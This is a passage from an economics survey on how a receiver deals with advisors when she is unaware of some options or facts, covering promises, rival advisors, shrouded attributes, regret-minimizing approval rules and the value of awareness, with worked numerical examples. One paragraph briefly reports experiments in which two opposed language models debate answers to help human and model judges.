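Starting with A also takes more discipline than starting with B. If the broker says nothing, both would rather switch from A to B, which gives her 3 instead of 2 and him 2 instead of 0. If he expects her to switch, he can keep quiet and wait for B. The round-by-round rule avoids this problem, provided she settles ties in his favor, because it never leaves them with a plan that both want to replace.

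Piermont studies neutral third-party planners who can enforce any rule but are aware only of what the two parties tell them. He looks for rules that waste no gains, give both parties reason to reveal everything, and never leave the receiver worse off than she would be alone. None of these rules gives her more than iterated revelation under the round-by-round rule. The best of them for the advisor lets him choose the plan, as long as she gets at least what she could get alone. In the investor example, this rule and the round-by-round rule both give her 4 and the broker 3.

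### Whether the advisor can rely on the promise

Once the broker has mentioned exchange rates, the investor would like to break her promise and take the plan worth 5. If he thinks she will do this with probability k, he expects 3(1 − k) + k from speaking and 2 from silence, so he speaks only if k is at most one half. If k is higher, he stays silent and she gets 3, although she could have had 4.

Piermont thinks an ordinary contract can often make the promise credible. The receiver signs a contract for her current choice, and the law already prevents her from changing it without the other party's consent. Such contracts aren't available in politics. In his example, a politician drafting climate rules consults a scientist who knows that melting permafrost releases methane. If he told her, she could write rules that are strict in some circumstances and looser in others. He wants strict rules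 everywhere, so he prefers not to tell her. She can hardly give him a veto over later drafts of a law.

Even a signed contract may not protect the advisor if the receiver can act on his information through someone else. An investor who has heard about exchange rates from one broker could buy asset A through another. The first broker is protected only if the contract covers all the money she has to invest, or if switching brokers would cost her too much.

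The promise also conflicts with the advice to keep her options open. In Piermont's earlier example, Hal was willing to pay to delay choosing a phone because he suspected that he would hear of a better one. The investor does the opposite and ties herself to B. Suppose that, with probability q, she will read about exchange rates in a newspaper before it is too late. Without the promise, she gets 5 if she reads about them and 3 if she doesn't, or 3 + 2q on average. With the promise she gets 4, so she should stay uncommitted if q is above one half and bind herself if it is below. Hal could expect new phones to appear in the shops, but the investor gains nothing by waiting if only her broker can supply the facts she is missing.

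### News about the option she has already chosen

Piermont assumes that revelations never change the value of options the receiver already knows. In the investor example, asset B is worth 3 on average whether or not she has heard of exchange rates. He acknowledges that this rules out revelations that overturn what the receiver thought she understood.

The assumption fails in the earlier choice between a safe 50 and an apparent 70 that a hidden drawback would reduce to 0. Suppose the drawback exists and the advisor earns a commission of 5 on the recommended option. The receiver follows the procedure and commits to the option that looks worth 70. If the advisor then tells her about the drawback, she will propose the safe option, and he will refuse because he would lose his commission. The promise has removed his reason to hide the drawback, since he gets 5 whether or not he reveals it, but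 it has also stopped her from using the information. Without the promise, she could have switched to the safe option if she had heard about the drawback from someone else in time.

She would do better to guarantee his income and stay free to choose. If she promises to pay him slightly more than 5 whenever something he reveals makes her give up the recommended option, he gains by revealing it. She then takes the safe option and keeps nearly 45 instead of getting 0. To set the payment, she has to know roughly how much he would lose, and he has an incentive to exaggerate it.

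Pram and Schipper study schemes with payments of this kind. Piermont reports that their conclusions roughly agree with his: an efficient scheme must let people reveal what they know in stages, and whoever runs it must be able to make binding commitments.

Piermont also assumes that the advisor is aware of everything the receiver is. Suppose instead that each knows of an option the other has never heard of:

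| Option | Who knows of it | Receiver's payoff | Advisor's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Both | 0 | 0 |
| The receiver's idea | Receiver | 1 | 2 |
| The advisor's idea | Advisor | 2 | 1 |

If only the receiver or only the advisor reveals an idea, an efficient scheme has to adopt it, because it is better for both than doing nothing. If both reveal their ideas and the scheme adopts the receiver's, she gets 1, but she could have gotten 2 by hiding it. If the scheme adopts the advisor's idea, he could have done better by hiding it. One of them always has a reason to keep quiet, so no scheme can guarantee both full revelation and an efficient choice.

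### An advisor with the opposite interest

A receiver who can't make a credible promise may be able to find a second advisor who wants her to hear what the first one is hiding. Milgrom and Roberts showed that a well-informed receiver could get the truth from a single advisor, but they also considered a receiver who doesn't think strategically or doesn't know what is relevant. Competition can protect her if, whenever she is about to make the wrong choice, at least one informed advisor prefers the choice she would make with full information. That advisor can prove the facts that change her mind, so she can't end up with the wrong choice in equilibrium, even if she draws no conclusions from silence.

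This argument seems to carry over to a receiver who is unaware of the drawback. If a seller of the safe option knows about the drawback, he tells her, so she doesn't need to know to ask about it. But she has to understand what he tells her, and some buyers in Li and Schipper's experiment failed to understand what they were told.

Awareness of unawareness gives her a further advantage, because she can learn from a rival who finds nothing to criticize. An advisor can't prove that he has mentioned every drawback, but a competitor who would have gained by mentioning one has presumably looked for it. Suppose she starts with a 40 percent chance that the recommended option has a hidden drawback that makes it worth 0. She would refuse it, since her limit is about 29 percent. Let s be the probability that the rival would know about such a drawback and tell her. If he says nothing, the chance that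 it exists falls to:

0.4·(1 − s) ÷ (1 − 0.4·s)

| Chance that the rival would know and tell her, s | Chance of a hidden drawback after he says nothing |
|---|---|
| 0% | 40% |
| 40% | 29% |
| 80% | 12% |
| 100% | 0% |

She now accepts the option if s is at least 40 percent. To estimate s, she has to judge how well the rival knows the field and what he would gain by speaking, but she still doesn't need any idea of what the drawback might be.

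Opposed advisors can also offset each other's scare stories. The receiver in Alon's model, who put a weight of 0.3 on the worst payoff she could imagine, changed her mind when one advisor mentioned a 1 percent chance that the recommended option would pay nothing. If each advisor mentions such a chance for the other's option, she values the recommended option at about 48.5 and the safe one at about 34.7, so she again prefers the recommended one.

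The investor can gain more from consulting a rival advisor than from making a promise to her current one. Suppose she also talks to a broker who earns a commission only on asset A. He tells her about exchange rates because she will then hold A when the rate is favorable. She gets 5, compared with 4 from the promise. But if she has already given the first broker a veto, she can't use this information to get more than 4, so she should look for a rival before she commits.

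Researchers have compared one advisor with two opposed ones in experiments with language models. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024), judges chose between two answers to a question about a story that only the advisors could read. After hearing two models argue for opposite answers, model judges were right 76 percent of the time and human judges 88 percent, compared with 48 and 60 percent without any help. Judges also did better with two opposed advisors than with one. Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found the same advantage over a single advisor who argued for a randomly assigned answer. Compared with no advisor, debate clearly helped when the judge could not see the text, but results were mixed on tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters. In *AI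 Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025), people also judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately with two opposed advisors than with one. The judges in the reading experiments knew that the advisors had a text, what the question was and which two answers were possible. They were uncertain about the answer, so the results are weak evidence about a judge who has never thought of the question.

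### Rivals who prefer silence

Advisors who compete for the same customer may still share an interest in what she doesn't hear. Suppose two brokers sell similar funds that look worth 70 but are worth only 40 because of an exit fee she has never heard of. A savings account is worth 50. Each broker earns 10 if she buys his fund and has an even chance of selling it to her, so he expects 5. If either mentions exit fees, she chooses the savings account and both brokers earn nothing. Neither therefore has a reason to mention the fee, though they compete on everything else. The bank that offers the savings account would gladly tell her about the fee, but she has to think of asking the bank.

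If one of the funds had no exit fee, its broker would seem to have a good reason to mention the other funds' fees. *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) explains why even such a seller may keep quiet. Suppose a hotel room costs 100 to provide. Most hotels charge 80 and recover the rest from guests who hadn't thought about the price of the minibar. A hotel that charges 100 and sells drinks at cost could warn guests about its competitors' minibar prices. But a guest who has heard the warning does best to book the room for 80 and bring her own drinks, so the warning helps her without winning the hotel any business.

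Price competition can also leave the receiver uninformed. In the earlier building example, correcting a faulty design after signing costs 10, and the builder can charge 30 on top of that. Suppose the work costs 100 if the design is right from the start, and two builders have noticed the fault. Each wants the contract and the later charges, so they bid each other down to 70. The winner later charges the buyer 40 for the correction, so she pays 110 in all. The lower bid returns the 30 to her, but nobody tells her about the fault, and she pays 10 for avoidable work.

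She could instead offer a reward of 5 for pointing out faults before she invites bids. If both builders have noticed the fault, neither gains by staying silent, since they would compete away any profit from the later charges. Either would then take the reward, and she would pay 105. If only one builder has noticed the fault, though, a reward of 5 won't tempt him, because he can bid just under 100, win, and make nearly 30 on the later charges. Herweg and Schmidt (2020) studied procurement in which sellers may know of design flaws that the buyer hasn't conceived of. Piermont reports that they derived an efficient scheme that uses competition between sellers to reveal the flaws. For the wider class of problems with several agents and unawareness, Francetich and Schipper describe the design of optimal mechanisms as an open problem.

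Consulting more people doesn't help if they all prefer to leave out the same thing. Hu and Sobel (2022), in *Getting Permission*, study a manager who can carry out a project only if at least one of her experts supports it. Their model applies in much the same way to a receiver who can choose a project only if someone has told her about it.

Suppose the manager would prefer project X, but both of her experts would rather she chose Y. If each expects the other to mention X, neither loses by mentioning it too, because she will choose X anyway. Both mentioning X is therefore an equilibrium. But an expert who leaves X out never does worse, and he does better if the other expert also leaves it out. Hu and Sobel show that this kind of reasoning rules out every equilibrium except the experts' favorite, in which the manager hears about Y and not X. She can't improve on that outcome by consulting the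 experts one after another, in any order. Adding a third expert who also prefers Y doesn't change it either, but a single expert who prefers X and knows about it will tell her.

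## What distrust costs when the advice is good

A receiver who can't find a rival advisor willing to speak, and can't make a credible promise to the one she has, can still refuse his recommendations. Refusing protects her from drawbacks he hasn't mentioned, but she also turns down good options. Economists measure this loss as regret, the payoff of the best choice in hindsight minus the payoff she got.

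In the running example, the safe option is worth 50, and the recommended one is worth 70 if it is sound and 0 if it has a hidden drawback. A receiver who considers that there may be a drawback and follows the worst-case rule always refuses, so she loses 20 whenever the recommended option is sound. A receiver who always accepts loses 50 whenever the option has the drawback.

### Accepting some of the time

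She can lower the larger of these two figures by leaving the decision partly to chance. Suppose she accepts with probability p. If the option is sound, her expected regret is 20(1 − p), because she misses the extra 20 whenever she refuses. If it has the drawback, her expected regret is 50p. Raising p lowers the first figure and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

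20(1 − p) = 50p, which means p = 2/7

Her expected regret is then about 14.3 in either case. (The highest chance of a drawback at which she should accept was also 2/7, but that was a belief about the option, while this is how often she takes it.)

How the three policies compare depends on how often the advice is bad:

| Share of recommended options with the drawback | Average regret, always refuse | Average regret, always accept | Average regret, accept with probability 2/7 |
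|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 0 | 14.3 |
| 10% | 18 | 5 | 14.3 |
| 20% | 16 | 10 | 14.3 |
| 29% | 14.3 | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| 50% | 10 | 25 | 14.3 |
| 100% | 0 | 50 | 14.3 |

Mixing never beats both of the simpler policies. It suits a receiver who has no idea whether the share of bad advice is above or below 29 percent. If she has good reason to think the share is near 10 percent, she should accept every time, because she would lose more than three times as much by always refusing.

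The 14.3 is also an average over her own coin toss. Once the coin has landed, she has either made the right choice or lost the full 20 or 50. A receiver who won't toss a coin compares 20 with 50 and refuses, as she would under the worst-case rule. The two rules lead to different choices when the recommended option looks better. If it looked worth 120, she could lose 70 by refusing and still only 50 by accepting, so she would accept to limit her regret, while the worst-case rule would still have her refuse.

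To calculate p, she has to guess how bad the drawback could be. If it would leave her with −1,000 instead of 0, she should accept only about 2 percent of the time, and her largest expected regret rises to 19.6. It can't rise above 20, however bad the unknown is, because she can always refuse.

Limiting regret has a weakness when the advisor decides which options she sees. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) gives an example with three projects, X, Y and Z. A planner who minimizes the largest regret chooses Y alone when Z is available, but X and Y together when it isn't, although she never chooses Z. An advisor could exploit this. Suppose he mentions a gamble that pays 110 if there is no drawback and loses 20 if there is one:

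| Option | No drawback | Drawback exists | Largest regret before he mentions the gamble | Largest regret afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 50 | 50 | 20 | 60 |
| Recommended | 70 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Gamble | 110 | −20 | | 70 |

If she doesn't toss a coin, she chooses the safe option before hearing about the gamble and the recommended one afterward. The worst-case rule protects her from this trick, because the safe option has the highest minimum payoff in both cases.

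Like discounting every recommendation by the same amount, these policies give the advisor no reason to tell her more.

### Rejecting proposals at random

Guo and Shmaya (2023), in *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice*, work out acceptance rules that do affect what the advisor shows. The advisor knows which projects are available and proposes some of them to the receiver, as a university department proposes candidates to the administration. He can hide projects but can't invent them, and she can see what each proposed project is worth to both of them. She then chooses one of the proposed projects or none, in which case they both get 0.

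The decision maker doesn't know what the advisor has held back and has no estimate of it. Before he proposes anything, she commits to a rule that minimizes her largest possible regret. Her regret is the value of the best available project minus what she gets on average under the rule.

Suppose her payoffs can be anywhere from 0 to 1, and his from m to 1, where m is the least that any project is worth to him. He proposes project A, which gives him 1 and her 0.5. If she always approves A, he will propose it even when he also has a project worth 1 to her, and she will lose 0.5. If she always rejects A, it may be the only project he has, and she will again lose 0.5. No rule that either always approves or always rejects each project can guarantee her a smaller regret.

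She can do better by approving A with probability m. He then expects only m from proposing it, which is no more than he would get from the project she prefers, so he has no reason to hide that one. For an advisor who may propose only one project, Guo and Shmaya's rule is:

- if the project is worth at least 1/(2 − m) to her, she approves it for certain
- if it is worth less, she approves it with probability m/u, where u is what it is worth to him

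Her largest regret is (1 − m)/(2 − m). If m is 0.2, the cutoff is about 0.56 and her largest regret is about 0.44. She approves A one time in five. If another project were worth 0.5 to her and gave him only 0.4, she would approve it half the time. She is stricter with projects he likes more because he is more tempted to propose them in place of something better.

Every project below the cutoff gives him the same 0.2 on average, so he may as well propose the one that gives her the highest expected payoff. If he has a project above the cutoff, he proposes that instead. To get these better proposals, she must sometimes reject a project that she would have liked and that had no competitor.

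Guo and Shmaya suggest this may help explain why American firms require returns on new investments that are much higher than their cost of capital. It may also explain why a university sometimes turns down an acceptable candidate.

### Letting the advisor propose more than one

Rejection is a wasteful way to discipline the advisor because it leaves both him and the decision maker with nothing. If he may propose several projects, she can use her own favorite, instead of rejection, as the alternative to his.

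Her rule for several proposals depends on the payoff he could expect from each project if he proposed it alone. In the hardest case for her, where m is 0, she approves a lone project for certain if it is worth at least 0.75 to her, and with probability 1/(4(1 − v)) if it is worth a smaller amount v. For project A, that probability is one half. When he proposes several projects, she promises him the highest of these expected payoffs, then chooses among the projects at random, using the odds that are best for her while keeping this promise.

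Suppose he also has project B, which gives him 0.4 and her 0.9. He would expect 0.5 from proposing A alone and 0.4 from proposing B alone, so she has to promise him 0.5. She can do this by choosing A one time in six and B otherwise:

| What he may propose | What he proposes | His expected payoff | Her expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One project | A, which she approves | 1 | 0.50 |
| Several, but he hides B | A, which she approves half the time | 0.5 | 0.25 |
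| Several, and he shows both | A and B | 0.5 | 0.83 |

Showing her B helps her a great deal and leaves him no worse off because, like the broker with a veto, he keeps what he could have secured by staying silent. Guo and Shmaya note that if he is indifferent, she can make him prefer to show it by raising the chance of approval very slightly for each extra project he shows.

In this case, her largest possible regret falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Two proposals are enough, as long as one is the project he would most like to propose and the other is her favorite. Asking for more can improve her payoff in particular cases but doesn't lower her largest possible regret any further.

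Once he has shown her both projects, she would rather take B for certain. If he expects her to do this, he will show her only A. She therefore needs to be able to commit to two unattractive choices: sometimes rejecting every project, and sometimes choosing one that is worse for her than another he has shown her. Guo and Shmaya find that if she can commit only to rejection, she can do no better than use the rule for a single proposal.

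Organizations can vary the chance of approval without randomizing. Guo and Shmaya take an example from Ross's (1986) survey of twelve large manufacturers. An employee had several ideas for reducing a heater's energy use but could propose only one. Division headquarters decided on small projects, while larger ones went to a corporate committee and needed enthusiastic support from several managers, who cared more about new markets than about cutting costs. The employee proposed a small project. The procedure discouraged employees from proposing large projects just because they were large, but it would also have stopped some good ones.

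### Banning projects she would like

A receiver who can estimate which projects the advisor is likely to have can simply ban some projects. In Armstrong and Vickers's *A Model of Delegated Project Choice* (2010), the receiver decides which projects to permit, and the advisor picks his favorite from those that are both permitted and available. She can check the project he picks but doesn't know what else he could have picked.

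An example in an earlier version of the paper (Armstrong and Vickers 2008) shows why a decision maker may ban a project she would like. The advisor always has two projects. Each is equally likely to be good, giving her 1 and him 0.5, or mediocre, giving her 0.1 and him 0.9.

| What he has | Chance | She gets if she permits both kinds | She gets if she bans mediocre projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two good projects | 25% | 1 | 1 |
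| One of each | 50% | 0.1 | 1 |
| Two mediocre projects | 25% | 0.1 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.325 | 0.75 |

The ban lowers her payoff by 0.1 a quarter of the time, when he has nothing better to offer. It raises her payoff by 0.9 half the time, because he has to use the good project he would otherwise have ignored. If he had only one project, the ban would just lower her average from 0.55 to 0.5, so she can justify refusing projects she wants only if he sometimes has an alternative.

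She can lose less from the ban by approving a mediocre project half the time. An advisor with one mediocre and one good project then expects 0.45 from proposing the mediocre one and 0.5 from proposing the good one, so he still proposes the good one, and her average rises to 0.7625. But this works only if he loses the other project when she rejects his choice. If he can propose it afterward, he proposes the mediocre one first, and her average falls to about 0.54.

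In another example, Armstrong and Vickers let the number of projects vary. Each project is equally likely to be worth anything from −1 to 1 to the receiver and from 0 to 1 to the advisor. If the advisor has two projects on average, the receiver should reject his favorites unless they are worth at least 0.33 to her. If he has ten, the minimum rises to 0.71. She should therefore turn down more projects that would benefit her when she thinks he has more to choose from.

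Strict rules have another drawback if the advisor has to look for projects. Armstrong and Vickers find that he puts less effort into searching when she rejects more projects, because he is less likely to benefit from what he finds. In that version of the model, she may even permit some projects that are slightly bad for her so that he keeps looking.

### Projects she can't see and projects she can't conceive of

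The receivers in these two models don't know which projects the advisor has, but they can describe every project he might have. Armstrong and Vickers's receiver also knows how likely each kind is. A receiver who has never conceived of a project can't assign it a probability, so she can't work out which bans would benefit her on balance.

Guo and Shmaya's receiver needs to know less beforehand, only the range of possible payoffs. Her rule depends only on what a project is worth, so she can apply it to a kind of project she had never heard of until the advisor proposed it. Guo and Shmaya don't discuss unawareness, but their rule appears to suit a receiver who suspects that she is missing options. It avoids the problem that Auster and Pavoni's investor had when she could permit only the funds she could name.

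The rule helps much less if she is missing facts. It depends on her valuing a project correctly once she has seen it. If the recommended option has a drawback she has never thought of, she will apply the rule to the 70 she sees instead of the 0 she would get. She also has to know what the advisor stands to gain. If he hides a commission, she will underestimate his gain from a project and approve it too often. Guo and Shmaya leave the case of a receiver who can't observe the advisor's payoffs to future research.

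### Whether more awareness always helps

The receiver would lose less by distrusting good advice if she knew more about her situation. In *The value of information and the value of awareness*, Quiggin (2016) compares the benefit of learning that a possibility exists with the benefit of learning whether it is true. The value of awareness is how much her average payoff rises when she takes every possibility into account. The value of information is the further rise when she also finds out, before choosing, which one is true.

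In an earlier version of the paper, Quiggin (2013) works through a case with two equally likely states. Suppose they are a wet season and a dry one. A farmer who prepares only for the wet season harvests 100 if it comes and nothing if it doesn't, and the reverse is true if she prepares only for the dry season. She can also prepare for both and harvest h in either. A farmer who has never thought of dry seasons prepares for wet ones and harvests 50 on average. One who is aware of both but can't predict the weather harvests h, and one who can predict it harvests 100.

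| Harvest if she prepares for both, h | Value of awareness | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 80 | 30 | 20 |
| 100 | 50 | 0 |

The two values always add up to 50. Awareness is worth most when the farmer can prepare for the new possibility without giving up much else. If every measure against drought costs her as much in a wet year as it saves in a dry one, knowing that droughts exist doesn't help her until she can predict them.

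The same definitions apply to the safe and recommended options. If 10 percent of recommended options have the drawback, a receiver who is unaware of it always accepts and gets 63 on average. If she learns about the drawback and how common it is, she still accepts, so awareness is worth nothing to her. Finding out which options have it would raise her average to 68. If half of the recommended options have the drawback, she averages 35 when unaware, 50 when aware, because she then refuses, and 60 if she can tell which options are sound. Awareness is then worth 15 and information 10.

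Quiggin also considers a cautious person who doesn't think about the weather and looks only at plans that give the same result whatever happens. In the farming example, she prepares for both seasons without knowing why this is wise, and learning about the seasons separately is worth nothing to her. Caution can therefore substitute for awareness, but it generally means giving up some average return for a certain result, a loss that Quiggin calls the certainty premium. When 10 percent of recommended options have the drawback, a receiver who insists on the safe 50 gives up 13 on average.

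In these calculations, awareness can't do harm, because a person who becomes aware of a possibility also learns how likely it is. Filiz-Ozbay's insurance customer heard about a rare kind of damage without learning how likely it was, and paid far too much to insure against it. An advisor can also be more open with someone who knows less, as with Auster and Pavoni's receiver who had heard of only one action.

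True information can also do harm. Galanis (2015), in *The value of information under unawareness*, studies a person who understands his choices and has accurate beliefs about everything he is aware of. What he is aware of depends on the circumstances, so whether something has occurred to him is evidence about them. He misreads this evidence, and can choose worse with more information than with less. In standard models without unawareness, more information never makes a person choosing alone worse off.

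A selective advisor can produce a similar result more simply. Suppose 40 percent of recommended options are sound, 20 percent have false accounts, and 40 percent have a rule that locks up the buyer's money. Either fault makes the option worth 0. The receiver has thought of false accounts but not of the lock-up, and she correctly believes that sound options are twice as common as those with false accounts. She values the recommended option at about 47, so she takes the safe 50. If the advisor then shows her a genuine audit proving that the accounts are accurate, she values the option at 70 and accepts. But only half the options with accurate accounts are sound, so she gets 35 on average. If advisors show her such an audit whenever the accounts are accurate, her overall average falls from 50 to 38.

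A receiver who is aware of her unawareness could avoid this loss by remembering that the audit rules out only the fault she had thought of. If she puts the chance of some other fault at one half, she keeps the safe option.

Hearing of more options can also discourage a cautious person from examining any of them. Auster and Che (2025) study someone who decides how many unfamiliar options to examine, and in what order, to minimize her largest possible regret. As the number of options grows, she often becomes more likely to examine none and keep what she has, because she fears spending effort on the wrong ones. Auster and Che suggest that recommendations can reduce this fear and encourage her to search. A receiver who ignores all advice because some of it is selective would lose that help as well.

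### When distrust is cheap

Let G be what the receiver gains by accepting a sound recommendation and L what she loses by accepting a bad one. Always refusing can cost her at most G, and always accepting at most L. If she accepts with probability G/(G + L), her largest expected regret is:

G·L/(G + L)

This figure is always below both G and L, so one small number is enough to keep it small. The next table changes one feature of the running example at a time:

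| Situation | G | L | How often to accept | Largest expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 20 | 50 | 29% | 14.3 |
| The safe option is worth 65 | 5 | 65 | 7% | 4.6 |
| A guarantee leaves her with at least 40 | 20 | 10 | 67% | 6.7 |
| She can leave after a one-year trial | 20 | 5 | 80% | 4.0 |

She loses little by refusing advice when her safe option is good. If that option is worth 65, she gives up only 5 by turning down a sound recommendation, and she hardly needs to judge the advisor. *Bounded Awareness, Heuristics and the Precautionary Principle* (Grant and Quiggin, 2012) treats the precautionary principle as a rule of thumb for people who may face unfavorable surprises and can't work out every consequence. Such a rule is most useful when people give up little by being cautious.

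A limit on how much she can lose saves her money in a different way, by letting her refuse less often. If a guarantee leaves her with at least 40, she can lose at most 10 by accepting, which is less than she might lose by refusing. In Guo and Shmaya's model, a receiver who knows that every project is worth at least 0.8 to her can approve every proposal and lose at most 0.2. But she has to be sure of the limit, and it must also hold for drawbacks she hasn't thought of, so a guarantee that covers only named faults isn't enough.

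The figures for the trial are yearly averages from the earlier example in which she chose again every year. She loses 50 in a bad first year, which averages 5 a year over all the years she will be choosing. As before, the trial works only if the drawback appears during it and she is free to leave.

Refusals can be reversible too. If the recommended option will still be available next year, and other customers will have discovered any serious drawback by then, she loses at most 20 by waiting. If the offer closes today, she could lose 20 for every year she would have kept the option.
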